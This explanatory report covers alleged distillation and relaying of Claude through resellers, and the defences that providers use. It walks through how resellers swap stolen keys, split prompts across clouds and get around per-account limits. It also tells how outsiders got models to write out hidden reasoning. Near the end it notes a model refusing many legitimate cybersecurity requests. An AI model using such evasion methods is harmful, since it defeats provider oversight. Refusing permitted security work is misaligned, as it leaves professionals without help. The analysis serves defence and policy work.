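Research projects also rely on these services. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Among 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language-model APIs, 21 used at least one. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

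At least one reseller openly markets to large companies. According to CNAS, CloseAI claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary expense. The client list is advertising and doesn't show what any of those companies used the service for.

### Subscriptions, affiliates and transcripts

Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, which a provider can keep low only if most subscribers use much less than the maximum. A team that uses one account all day pays far less than it would if it were charged per token, and the provider loses money. Small firms and groups of friends also share accounts to save money.

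A lab can also set up an affiliate that does not disclose who owns it. Anthropic claims that MiniMax used a shell company to build a proxy service that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Customers pay for ordinary access, so the service could earn revenue while collecting conversations for training. They have no reason to suspect that a competing lab owns it.

Anthropic infers MiniMax's purpose partly because the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. This is weak evidence, since customers in China can easily get Chinese models elsewhere, and a reseller with no interest in training data might also leave them out. Anthropic doesn't name the shell company or explain how it traced the company to MiniMax.

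Anthropic says some sellers of transcripts run proxy networks themselves, so they earn money by selling users access to Claude and then selling the saved conversations to labs. The users may not know that anyone saved the conversations they paid for. Qian also found several public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source. A lab can train on these files without sending Anthropic a request, so Anthropic's account monitoring can reveal at most the company that collected them.

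### Four kinds of signal

CNAS divides the signs of distillation into four kinds:

- Prompt signals come from the text of the request and the answer. Examples are instructions to write out reasoning or to grade thousands of answers.
- Identity signals come from the account, including its email address, payment card, billing address and age. They also show whether the key belongs to the person using it.
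- Network signals show where the request came from and whether that matches the country on the account.
- Behavioural signals emerge over time, for example when many accounts use the same template or move to a new model on the day of its release.

No single signal, including country of origin, can conclusively distinguish a reseller from a local business. Qian points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. CNAS found a concentration of reseller software in Singapore and Hong Kong, which may explain part of that lead, but Singapore also has many technology companies.

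What each company can see depends on its position in the chain:

| Company | Prompt | Identity | Network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider selling directly | Yes | Its customer's account | Its customer's address | All requests from the account |
| Model provider behind an aggregator or reseller | Yes | Usually the intermediary's account | The intermediary's address | Many customers' requests mixed together |
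| Model provider whose model runs on a cloud service | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Cloud provider running the model | Yes, but contracts limit its use | Its customer's account | Its customer's address | Requests on its own service only |
| Aggregator | Yes, as it passes through | Its customer's account | Its customer's address | The customer's requests to every model it offers |
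| Reseller that forwards requests | Yes | Its customer's account and payment | Its customer's address | Its own customers' requests only |
| Reseller that only sells keys | No | The buyer | Little | Little |

The table shows what each company could see, but some have little reason to look. An aggregator earns more when it handles more requests, and a reseller's customers pay it partly to keep them hidden. CNAS expects aggregators to cooperate more than resellers because aggregators would lose their business if American companies cut them off.

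### Where the customer's identity disappears

Suppose an engineer at a barred lab in Hangzhou wants Claude to solve a programming problem. She has used Alipay to buy credit from a reseller. Her software sends the prompt to the reseller's server in Hong Kong, along with a key that identifies her as a customer.

The server checks the engineer's balance, removes her key and attaches one from its pool. The new key belongs to a Singapore design studio's AWS account, and someone stole it months ago. Nothing in the forwarded request can be traced to her, though the reseller can still link the two keys through its own records.

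AWS receives a valid key, the studio's account details, the Hong Kong server's address and the full prompt. It runs Claude on its own chips, charges the studio and sends the answer back through Hong Kong, where the reseller can save a copy before passing it on. Anthropic does not see the prompt, the studio or the server's address, so even the false identity goes no further than AWS.

If the stolen key had been for Anthropic's own API, Anthropic would have seen the studio's account and the prompt. CNAS notes that a reseller can disguise everything except the prompt, because the model can't answer without it. An investigator tracing the prompt to the engineer would need the reseller's records to link the keys and Alipay's records to find out who paid. A reseller outside the United States has little reason to keep such records or hand them over.

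### The gap between the cloud and the model provider

A hospital or bank may choose Bedrock because AWS promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. But that promise also prevents Anthropic, which knows the most about attacks on Claude, from examining the requests.

AWS can see those requests, but it may not know what to look for. Anthropic has studied how labs extract Claude's reasoning, while AWS runs many companies' models and would have to learn the signs of extraction for each. CNAS adds that privacy promises may limit how AWS uses the data internally, and that different teams often handle security, abuse and sales. Contracts between cloud and model providers can also leave it unclear who is responsible.

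Anthropic and AWS also have different interests. A lab that distils Claude may take customers from Anthropic, but AWS can sell the lab's new model too. AWS, Google and Microsoft already offer models from some of the labs accused of distillation. Cloud providers still have some reason to act, because they lose money when an attacker uses stolen cards, and Amazon and Google have large contracts with Anthropic to protect.

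A lab can exploit the gap by splitting its prompts between providers. If it sends a million similar prompts a day, half through Anthropic's API and half through Bedrock, each company sees 500,000. Anthropic can count only the prompts sent through its own API, so its published totals may leave out requests that went through a cloud provider.

AWS could close part of this gap without breaking its promise. It could check for distillation itself, or run a detector supplied by Anthropic on AWS servers and tell Anthropic only how many accounts it flagged. Customers' prompts would stay with AWS, although some customers might object to automated searches of their requests for signs of misuse.

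### What a company can monitor without reading prompts

Providers have to record usage to charge for it, so they always know how many tokens each account used and when. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to compare usage with the subscription price and to look for new accounts that immediately reach their limits. The agencies also recommend watching for round-the-clock automated use and for accounts shared across many network addresses, according to CyberInsider.

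An account that sends requests day and night for a month probably has several users or runs automatically. But an honest company may also process documents overnight, and a popular new app may reach its usage limits on its first day. The timing is more suspicious when hundreds of seemingly unrelated accounts start and stop together.

A provider can use payment records to connect such accounts, by checking whether many supposed customers share a card or repeatedly reverse their payments. Anthropic says the accounts it links to Alibaba used virtual cards and disposable email addresses. Company registers can show who owns a business customer, but they are less useful when a shell company hides the owner.

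An outsider can sometimes measure traffic between servers. Team Cymru found more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong that connected to a cluster of 304 reseller servers, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7 in eight days. Help Net Security reports that seventeen servers sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4. If those 81 gigabytes were all uncompressed text, at about four bytes per token, they contained around 20 billion tokens.

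The researchers could not see the prompts, and they acknowledged that the traffic did not prove distillation. The 58-to-1 ratio could come from a lab asking Claude to clean or grade long documents. But a coding tool produces a similar imbalance, because it resends the files and earlier conversation at every step and may receive only a few changed lines.

### What zero retention and encryption remove

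Under zero data retention, a provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. Businesses ask for this to protect their customers' data and their own secrets. The provider still keeps token counts for billing and, if the contract allows, can check a request while the model is answering it. But it cannot search old prompts, so if it discovers a new extraction method in September, it can't tell which accounts used it in July.

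The promise is hard for customers to check. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web link and fake AWS keys, so when someone used a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the exposed prompts included some marked for zero retention.

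In response, OpenRouter dropped three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints (access points to particular models) as eligible for zero retention. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the findings did not show a breach of the company's own systems, and it took some of the 125 off the list as a precaution. The test shows that a promise to retain nothing can prevent an honest provider from investigating abuse without stopping a thief who copies prompts as they arrive.

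Encryption can also hide the text from the company whose chips process it. In confidential computing, the customer's software sends an encrypted prompt to a protected area of the chip, which decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The cloud provider's staff and its other software can't read either. A detector would have to run inside the protected area and send out only a warning. Another method, homomorphic encryption, computes directly on encrypted data, but it is still far too slow for large language models.

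Neither method hides the account, the payment, or the time and approximate length of each request. A cloud provider could therefore detect a surge in traffic, but it couldn't tell whether the customer was extracting Claude's reasoning or translating a novel.

### Why limits per account are not enough

A provider could limit how many requests each account may send, but based on Anthropic's figures, this would restrict Alibaba far more than Moonshot. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts averaged fewer than six relayed requests a day each, while Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 at their peak.

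A limit of 100 requests per account per day would block almost 90% of Alibaba's traffic if that traffic were spread evenly across its accounts. It would not affect Moonshot's relaying unless a few accounts sent most of the requests. To catch an account that sends six requests a day, the provider would have to set the limit at five, which would make Claude useless to nearly every customer. Even a limit of 100 would interrupt many programmers, because a coding tool can send dozens of requests for a single task.

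Alibaba could also get around the limit by using more accounts. At 100 requests a day per account, its peak of nearly 3 million daily requests would take about 30,000 accounts, only somewhat more than the 24,000 in Anthropic's February post. A limit therefore raises the cost of a campaign by an amount that depends on the price of an account.

Looking for groups of accounts is more effective. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts together sent about 30,000 requests a day, and a group like that is easier to spot if its accounts share a proxy service, a payment method or a prompt template. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns across conversations and accounts, and Qian reports that it exposed a network of accounts producing spam. She argues that a carefully planned campaign would be harder to find, because its operators can divide a task into harmless-looking requests and mix them with ordinary customers'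 traffic.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when few accounts are bad. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillation campaigns, and a detector that flags 95% of the bad accounts and 0.5% of the honest ones. These figures are assumptions, since no provider has published its own.

The detector flags 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750 bad accounts and 0.005 × 9,995,000 = 49,975 honest ones. The share of flagged accounts that are bad is:

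4,750 / (4,750 + 49,975) ≈ 8.7%

If the provider banned every flagged account, about ten honest customers would lose access for each account it correctly closed. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes instead would take about 9,100 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work. For even half of the flagged accounts to be bad, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,100 honest accounts.

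A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the provider checks usage and then payment records, with equal accuracy. About 4,510 bad accounts and 250 honest ones would fail both checks, so nearly 95% of the accounts flagged by both would be bad.

In practice, the same honest customers may fail both checks. A start-up that runs software overnight may also pay with a virtual card and connect through several countries. If a fifth of the honest customers flagged by the first check also failed the second, about 10,000 honest accounts would still be flagged, and only 31% of the flagged accounts would be bad. Providers therefore gain more from an unrelated kind of evidence than from another measure of heavy use.

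Resellers also make it unclear what counts as a bad account, because one account may carry a lab's extraction prompts, a student's homework and a programmer's questions. The provider may be right to close the account for breaking the resale rules, but closing it doesn't identify the lab or show that every user was distilling.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Companies could see more of a campaign by comparing what they know. Team Cymru has given AI providers the addresses of the reseller servers it found. The NSA, CISA and the FBI want model providers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare activity, and the White House announced in April 2026 that it would share information about distillation with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

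CNAS proposes a permanent forum where companies exchange warnings in real time. It suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have already begun to share information. xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June, and CNAS also wants to admit aggregators such as OpenRouter. The National Security Agency could add what it knows about who is behind an account or a network of resellers.

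The forum could share hashes instead of prompts. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to an unfamiliar text. If Anthropic and Google both recorded the hash of the same unusual instruction, they would know that both had received it, without showing each other the rest of the conversation. Social-media companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist videos.

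Changing one letter produces a different hash, so the method works poorly when prompts vary. It could detect the fixed instruction that Alibaba allegedly added to every request, but only if the companies hashed the instruction separately from the question that followed. Special hashes can match similar texts, but they also reveal more about their content. Hashing doesn't protect short or predictable data. For example, the older, common type of network address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can hash all of them within minutes to find a match.

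The US Stored Communications Act limits when a provider may disclose its customers' communications and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. CNAS considers it unsettled how the Act applies to sharing across the industry. But the Act lets a provider give records other than the content of communications, such as account details, to anyone except a government body, so sharing these between companies may be less of a problem than CNAS suggests. Sharing hashed prompts is more doubtful because the hashes are made from content. Under European law, a network address can be personal data, so a company would need a legal ground to share it, such as preventing fraud.

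Competition law matters because the forum's members would be rivals, who could use meetings about abuse to exchange prices or agree on which customers to refuse. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress protected such sharing in a 2015 law. Distillation doesn't clearly fit these rules, since the attacker uses a commercial service instead of breaking into a network. CNAS therefore wants the two agencies to issue new guidance that covers it. That guidance would not release AWS from its promise to customers, so AWS would still have to keep customers' prompts out of anything it shared.

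If one provider wrongly lists a start-up in a shared warning, the start-up could lose access to every leading model on the same day. The forum could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that a person has investigated and by giving customers a way to appeal. But investigation takes time, and Qian reports that resellers can replace a banned proxy within hours.

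## What can a model's provider do to make it harder?

Closing suspicious accounts is a slow way to fight piggybacking, because resellers can replace them within hours. A provider can also make accounts harder to get, return less information with each answer, or change its answers to make them less useful for training.

### Regional bars and identity checks

Anthropic's ban on customers in China and on companies with majority Chinese ownership hinders both distillation and relaying, since both need access. Anthropic can close the account of a lab covered by the ban without proving what the lab did with the answers. But if Anthropic's accusations are accurate, the ban has not stopped determined labs. The largest campaign it describes came more than six months after it introduced the ownership rule.

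The bar also shuts out many people with no connection to an AI lab. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes how start-ups and other professionals use transfer stations to get steady access. Their requests unintentionally help hide the labs' activity. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. If Anthropic sold directly to ordinary Chinese users, resellers would have fewer unrelated requests to mix in, but labs could then pose as ordinary users.

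Providers can verify customers' identities, for example by asking for a government ID. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman has said the company uses identity verification, among other methods, to enforce its restrictions. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters used most. Johnson reports that OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the campaign it detected in July. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for some of its advanced models in April 2025, it accepted each ID for only one organisation every 90 days, so a reseller could not use one document to verify thousands of accounts.

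Published figures don't show how well these checks work. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total covers all kinds of misuse.

An identity check mainly makes each account more expensive. Suppose a reseller pays $30 for an account verified with someone else's ID. Moonshot's accounts averaged 56 relayed requests each in ten days. If Anthropic closed them after that, the $30 would add about 54 cents to the cost of each request. The tokens would cost only 5 to 12.5 cents per request at $5 per million, if the requests were as long as Lambert assumes. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 requests a day at their peak, so the $30 would add less than 4 cents per request even if the account lasted only one day. Identity checks therefore raise the cost per request most for campaigns that use many accounts with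 few requests each, which a daily limit on requests would miss.

Identity checks don't help against someone who steals an API key from a customer the provider has already verified. They also burden honest customers who lack an accepted document or don't want to give an AI company a copy of their passport.

A provider can also give new accounts a low limit and raise it after several weeks of normal, paid use. Suppose an account needs 30 days to reach its full limit, and the provider usually detects misuse within ten. A replacement for a banned account would then usually be caught before its limit rose. A reseller could respond by opening accounts months before it needs them. Among honest customers, the low starting limit would mostly hurt start-ups whose products become popular in their first week.

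### The hidden checks in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic added hidden checks to Claude Code that looked for signs of Chinese use. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported on 1 July that the company was removing them after a cybersecurity newsletter described them. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the checks on X and called them an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba to ban employees using Claude Code from July 10*. He said his team had since developed stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the checks "for a while".

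*Claude Code скрыто отслеживал пользователей из Китая* (2026), an article in the Russian computer-security magazine Хакер, explains how the checks worked, based on the findings of a web developer known as Thereallo. The checks ran only if the user had set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's. The program compared the new address with a hidden list of Chinese companies, resellers and unofficial gateways, and searched it for the names of labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. It also checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone.

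Claude Code recorded the results in the line of the prompt that gives the model today's date. It used one of four nearly identical apostrophes in "Today's", which is enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If the time zone was Chinese, it also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. Users saw an ordinary date, but Anthropic could read the marks. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that Anthropic had also disguised the code and left the checks out of its release notes.

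Putting the marks in the prompt made sense because the prompt is the one thing a reseller has to forward. The marks could also have exposed relaying. If a programmer connected Claude Code to Moonshot's service and Moonshot passed the request to Claude, Anthropic would have received a prompt marked as addressed to a Chinese lab. One can only guess whether the marks contributed to Anthropic's accusations.

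Thereallo compared the checks to spyware and called them a serious breach of trust, because Anthropic hadn't told users that it was collecting this information or why. The developer also thought the checks were easy to evade and most likely to catch ordinary programmers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. The marks revealed little about any one person, and most users never triggered them. But a coding tool can read a programmer's files and run commands, so its users have to trust that it does only what its maker has disclosed.

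Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*). Its notice cited "back-door risks" (Business Today, *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code*). Alibaba also had other reasons for the ban. Anthropic had accused it of distillation in June, and Alibaba was recommending its own coding tool, Qoder, as a replacement. Anthropic's ownership rule already barred Alibaba's employees from using Claude Code.

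### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

Many providers used to return token probabilities along with the text but have since restricted them because they help outsiders copy a model, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Without the probabilities, a lab copying a model can train only on the text. The restriction also affects developers who used the probabilities to judge how sure a model was of its answer, and outsiders who used them to test which model is behind an API. This makes relaying harder to detect.

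OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also hide their models' full reasoning and give customers a summary of it with the answer. Some also return the full reasoning in encrypted form, but in the summer of 2026 outsiders got the models to write it out. Johnson reports that OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that let users move encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another. Google had also blocked the extraction by the time Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues ran the experiments in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

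Fixing this flaw may not be enough, because the summaries still reveal a lot. Javaheri and colleagues trained some small models on the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and others on only what any API customer receives. After reinforcement learning, both groups did about equally well on difficult mathematics problems. Earlier studies tested such models before reinforcement learning, when hiding the reasoning can still appear to work. Labs that distil usually do reinforcement learning afterwards, so the later measurement is more relevant.

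Javaheri and colleagues think the rival model's reasoning only has to show the student model how to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because reinforcement learning then makes the student solve them reliably. This suggests even an inaccurate version of the reasoning can help. But they tested only mathematics, on students with only 3 billion parameters, so hiding the reasoning may still protect a model's skill at long programming tasks or hinder a lab training a much larger model.

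A provider could hide more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a lab that wants to train on it. Summaries are still useful because they can keep a model from revealing passwords and keys it memorised in training, and they make a lab do extra work before it can use the material.

A provider can also have its model refuse questions on a particular subject. Claude Fable 5 declines many cybersecurity requests, and Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a rival that tried and failed to distil its cyber skills. Refusals also hinder relaying, since there is no answer to pass on. However, they also block legitimate questions from security professionals, which is easier to justify for hacking than for programming in general.

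### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that readers don't notice. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which tokens count as "green" at each position. The model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would, and anyone with the key can count them.

A student trained on this text picks up the habit. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this effect radioactivity. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, and a suspected student writes 10,000 tokens. The expected number of green ones is 5,000, with a standard deviation of:

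√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50

If the student writes 5,200 green tokens, that count is four standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a count this high about once in 30,000 tests. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites tests with far stronger evidence, where the probability of a chance result was below 10⁻³⁰ even though the test questions had not appeared in the training data.

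Watermarking a model's text doesn't make it worse for training other models. In *TextSeal* (2026), student models learned from reasoning that carried one of three watermarks. All of them picked up the watermark's pattern and improved on school mathematics problems about as much as a student model trained on unmarked text.

Watermarks could provide evidence that outsiders can check, unlike the providers' private records. If Anthropic had used a watermark, an independent expert with its key could test a lab's published weights for it. None of the companies has cited such a test to support its accusations.

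*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that the strength of the inherited pattern depends on the student's size, the training method and the share of marked text in its training data. A lab can therefore weaken the pattern by mixing in unmarked text. Code carries a weaker mark than ordinary prose because the model often has only one sensible choice for the next token. Javaheri and colleagues add that subtle patterns like these often disappear when someone rephrases the text. Even a clear pattern shows only that the student learned from Claude's text, which could have come from web pages or bought transcripts.

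A watermark could also help prove relaying. A relayed answer carries the original mark, while a model trained on such answers usually produces a weaker one. If a user had saved a long conversation with Kimi, someone with the watermark key could check it, and a mark as strong as Claude's own would suggest that Claude had written the answers.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to make a model's text bad for training while keeping it useful to readers. At many points in an answer, several tokens would do almost equally well, and the provider can favour the ones that would most harm a student model trained on them. Since the provider doesn't know the details of the rival's student, it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

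The harm from a possible next token x is the change in the proxy's loss after one small training step on that token:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η ∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Here θ is the proxy's weights, and p(x; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to x after the text so far. The loss ℓ measures how badly the proxy does on a chosen task, such as mathematics. The gradient, ∇log p(x; θ), is the change in the weights that raises the probability of x fastest, and η is the step size. If Δ(x) is positive, training the proxy to write x makes it worse at the task.

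The provider then samples the next token with probability:

q(x) ∝ exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λ Δ(x))

Here p_T(x) is the probability the teacher gives x, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary sampling. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "hence" 40%, the temperature is 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "hence". The weight for "so" becomes 0.6 × e^−0.5 ≈ 0.36 and the weight for "hence" becomes 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of "hence" is about 64%. Readers hardly notice the difference, but over thousands of tokens such choices can steer a student's training in the wrong direction.

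Calculating Δ exactly for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the proxy and move its weights slightly in the direction that increases its loss. They then compare the two copies:

Δ(x) ≈ [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

Here g is the gradient of the loss and ε is a very small number. Apart from a constant that λ can absorb, this gives nearly the same answer as the first formula. The tokens that would harm a student are those to which the worsened copy assigns a higher probability than the original does. The provider needs to run the small proxy only twice per generated token.

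In one test, the teacher still answered 70% of mathematics problems correctly, but training on its text left the student worse than it was before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random could alone do the same harm to the student, but it reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Libon and colleagues report that the student's accuracy fell by about 40% for a 20% drop in the teacher's.

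That is a large loss for a provider's customers. If a 20% drop takes a model from 90% correct answers to 72%, wrong answers nearly triple, from 10 in 100 to 28. A customer who can recognise a wrong answer would have to ask again, making about 25% more requests on average. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% drop would probably be too much for a company to accept.

The student also recovers more easily than the original test suggests. When Libon and colleagues made more realistic assumptions about the attacker, the 40% loss shrank to a few percent in some cases. Even an attacker with no more access than in the original test ended up with a student better than an undistilled one.

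Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths of the defence. When it cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, students trained on the teacher's text almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered text once they had all gone through reinforcement learning. They also did better than a model given reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the strongest setting, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, did lasting harm to the student.

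Researchers have since proposed several other defences of this kind. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to rewrite the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished it. In one version, a language model follows written instructions to do this, and can also be told to add a watermark. Another version calculates which changes would harm a student most. Libon and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested such defences against an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the unprocessed replies. A well-funded lab would try harder. However, Libon and colleagues attacked only antidistillation sampling, so some of the newer methods may resist attack better.

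Libon and colleagues say Anthropic already uses a cruder method. They cite a March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code, which showed that Anthropic's API added descriptions of invented tools to the prompt in some sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. The leak doesn't show whether this has ever harmed a rival's model.

### Altered answers for suspected accounts

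A provider can alter only the answers it sends to suspected accounts, leaving most customers unaffected. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend making subtle changes of this kind. They also report that Chinese labs check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures, so the changes would have to pass those checks and still spoil the training data. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for distillation without affecting legitimate customers.

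Altering the answers sent to suspected accounts could harm honest customers, who may own many of those accounts. Suppose a start-up has Claude read 10,000 invoices every night, and this automated use makes its account look suspicious. If 1% of the altered answers contain a wrong figure, the start-up will record 100 wrong amounts each night and have no reason to look for them.

A ban would do less damage in this case. The start-up would know it had lost access and could appeal or switch providers. If it received altered answers, it would keep paying for the service and relying on the results. If the customer is a hospital or an engineering firm, the mistakes could also injure people who have never used the model.

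The harm to honest customers depends on what the provider changes in its replies. Leaving out some explanation may only slow a customer down, while a false step in a calculation can do much more damage. Secretly switching to a weaker model would treat the customer much as a dishonest reseller does. A provider could reduce the risk by having a person review each case first, and by altering only replies to prompts that look like extraction. If it altered every reply on a reseller's account, the ordinary customers who share that account would get altered answers too.

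Altered answers, like the hidden checks in Claude Code, only work if they are secret. If customers learned that Anthropic deliberately gave some of them worse answers, anyone who got a bad answer might suspect they had been targeted.

### Why relaying is harder to deter

If Moonshot relays a programmer's request to Claude and the answer fixes her bug, Moonshot has a satisfied user, even if the exchange is useless for training.

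Antidistillation sampling can't prevent relaying, because it is designed to harm models trained on the answers while keeping the answers useful to readers. The more useful they remain, the less Moonshot loses by relaying them. Hiding the model's reasoning and token probabilities doesn't matter much either, since the programmer only wants her bug fixed, though it does make the saved conversation less valuable as training data.

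Anthropic can't spoil a relayed answer without making it worse for the person who reads it, who may not know that her question went to Claude. If she asked for a fix to her program and Anthropic altered it so that it broke the program, she would probably blame Kimi. That might discourage Moonshot from relaying questions, but only after she had been harmed.

Closing accounts works better against relaying than against distillation. A lab that distills keeps the training data it has already collected, but a company that relays needs a working account to serve each new request. It also needs answers quickly. If Anthropic delayed each answer to suspected accounts by ten seconds, a lab collecting data overnight would hardly notice, but a programmer whose session took 20 steps would wait more than three extra minutes. The delay would also affect honest customers wrongly suspected of relaying, but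 it wouldn't make their answers false.

Moonshot could respond by moving to other accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies' systems already switch to another route automatically when a provider blocks one. A delay would work only if Anthropic recognised the new accounts so quickly that Moonshot found it easier to let Kimi answer.

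## Would identity checks on cloud customers catch it?

Distillation and relaying both require accounts, and Anthropic says the labs it accuses used thousands of fraudulent ones. One response is to make every seller of computing find out who its customers are, as banks must. The US government proposed such a rule for cloud providers in January 2024, but its officials had hackers and large training runs in mind rather than people sending questions to a finished model.

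### How banks check their customers

Suppose a company called Merlion Data applies for a bank account. The bank has to identify the company, so it asks for its name, address and registration number and checks them against documents or a public register. It then looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. US banks generally have to identify everyone who owns at least 25%, plus one person who runs the business.

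The bank also rates each customer's risk. A bakery that deposits its takings every evening is a lower risk than a new trading company with an owner abroad. The rating determines how closely the bank watches for changes, such as a new owner or, in the bakery's case, new transfers of $2 million a month overseas. If the bank suspects a crime, it files a report with the US Treasury's financial-crime office and is not allowed to tell the customer.

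Money launderers often split large sums or send them through several banks, and US rules address both methods. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, adding up everything it knows one person has paid in. Splitting a sum to stay under the limit is itself a crime. A bank that forwards a transfer of $3,000 or more must pass on the sender's name and address. Labs use similar methods when they spread prompts over thousands of accounts or send them through a reseller.

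### From bank accounts to rented chips

The law firm Blank Rome traces the cloud proposal to executive orders from two presidents. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers who rent American servers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the plan to foreign resellers and to foreigners who train large AI models on American chips. The department's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains that hackers had rented American servers, carried out attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them.

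Researchers were proposing similar checks for AI safety. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that companies renting out chips should keep records on their customers and report high-risk ones to the government. They wanted a threshold, adjusted over time, that would cover only developers of the most advanced models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other researchers, covers how a cloud provider could verify identities, tell what kind of work its chips are doing and measure how much computing a customer uses.

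These proposals make sense for large training runs because such runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep 30,000 Nvidia H800 chips busy for more than three months at 40% of their top speed. Few customers rent that many chips, and the cloud provider has to know about each of these customers to bill them.

### What the proposed rule would require

The rule would apply to American companies that rent out computing, including resellers. Each company would write a customer identification programme and follow it before opening an account for a foreign customer. The company would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and keep a record of the network addresses the customer used. It could verify the customer's identity with documents or in other ways, as long as it reached a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The Department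 of Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers because it considered that too burdensome.

Beneficial owners would go through the same checks. The rule defines them as individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or have substantial control over it. The seller would keep its records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

The checks would apply to purchases of any size and to free trials. American customers would be mostly exempt, but the seller would have to establish that they and their beneficial owners are American. It would also have to make sure its foreign resellers ran equivalent checks. If a reseller failed to fix a problem, the seller would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

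Separately, a provider would have to report any foreign customer who used its chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department left the definition of "large" to later rules. Until then, Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training on a single large cluster.

The rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners or countries, but only in response to "malicious cyber-enabled activities". These are unlawful attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Asking Claude a million programming questions from false accounts doesn't clearly fit this definition. Anthropic would have a better case if a lab had extracted Claude's hidden reasoning, since that information is confidential.

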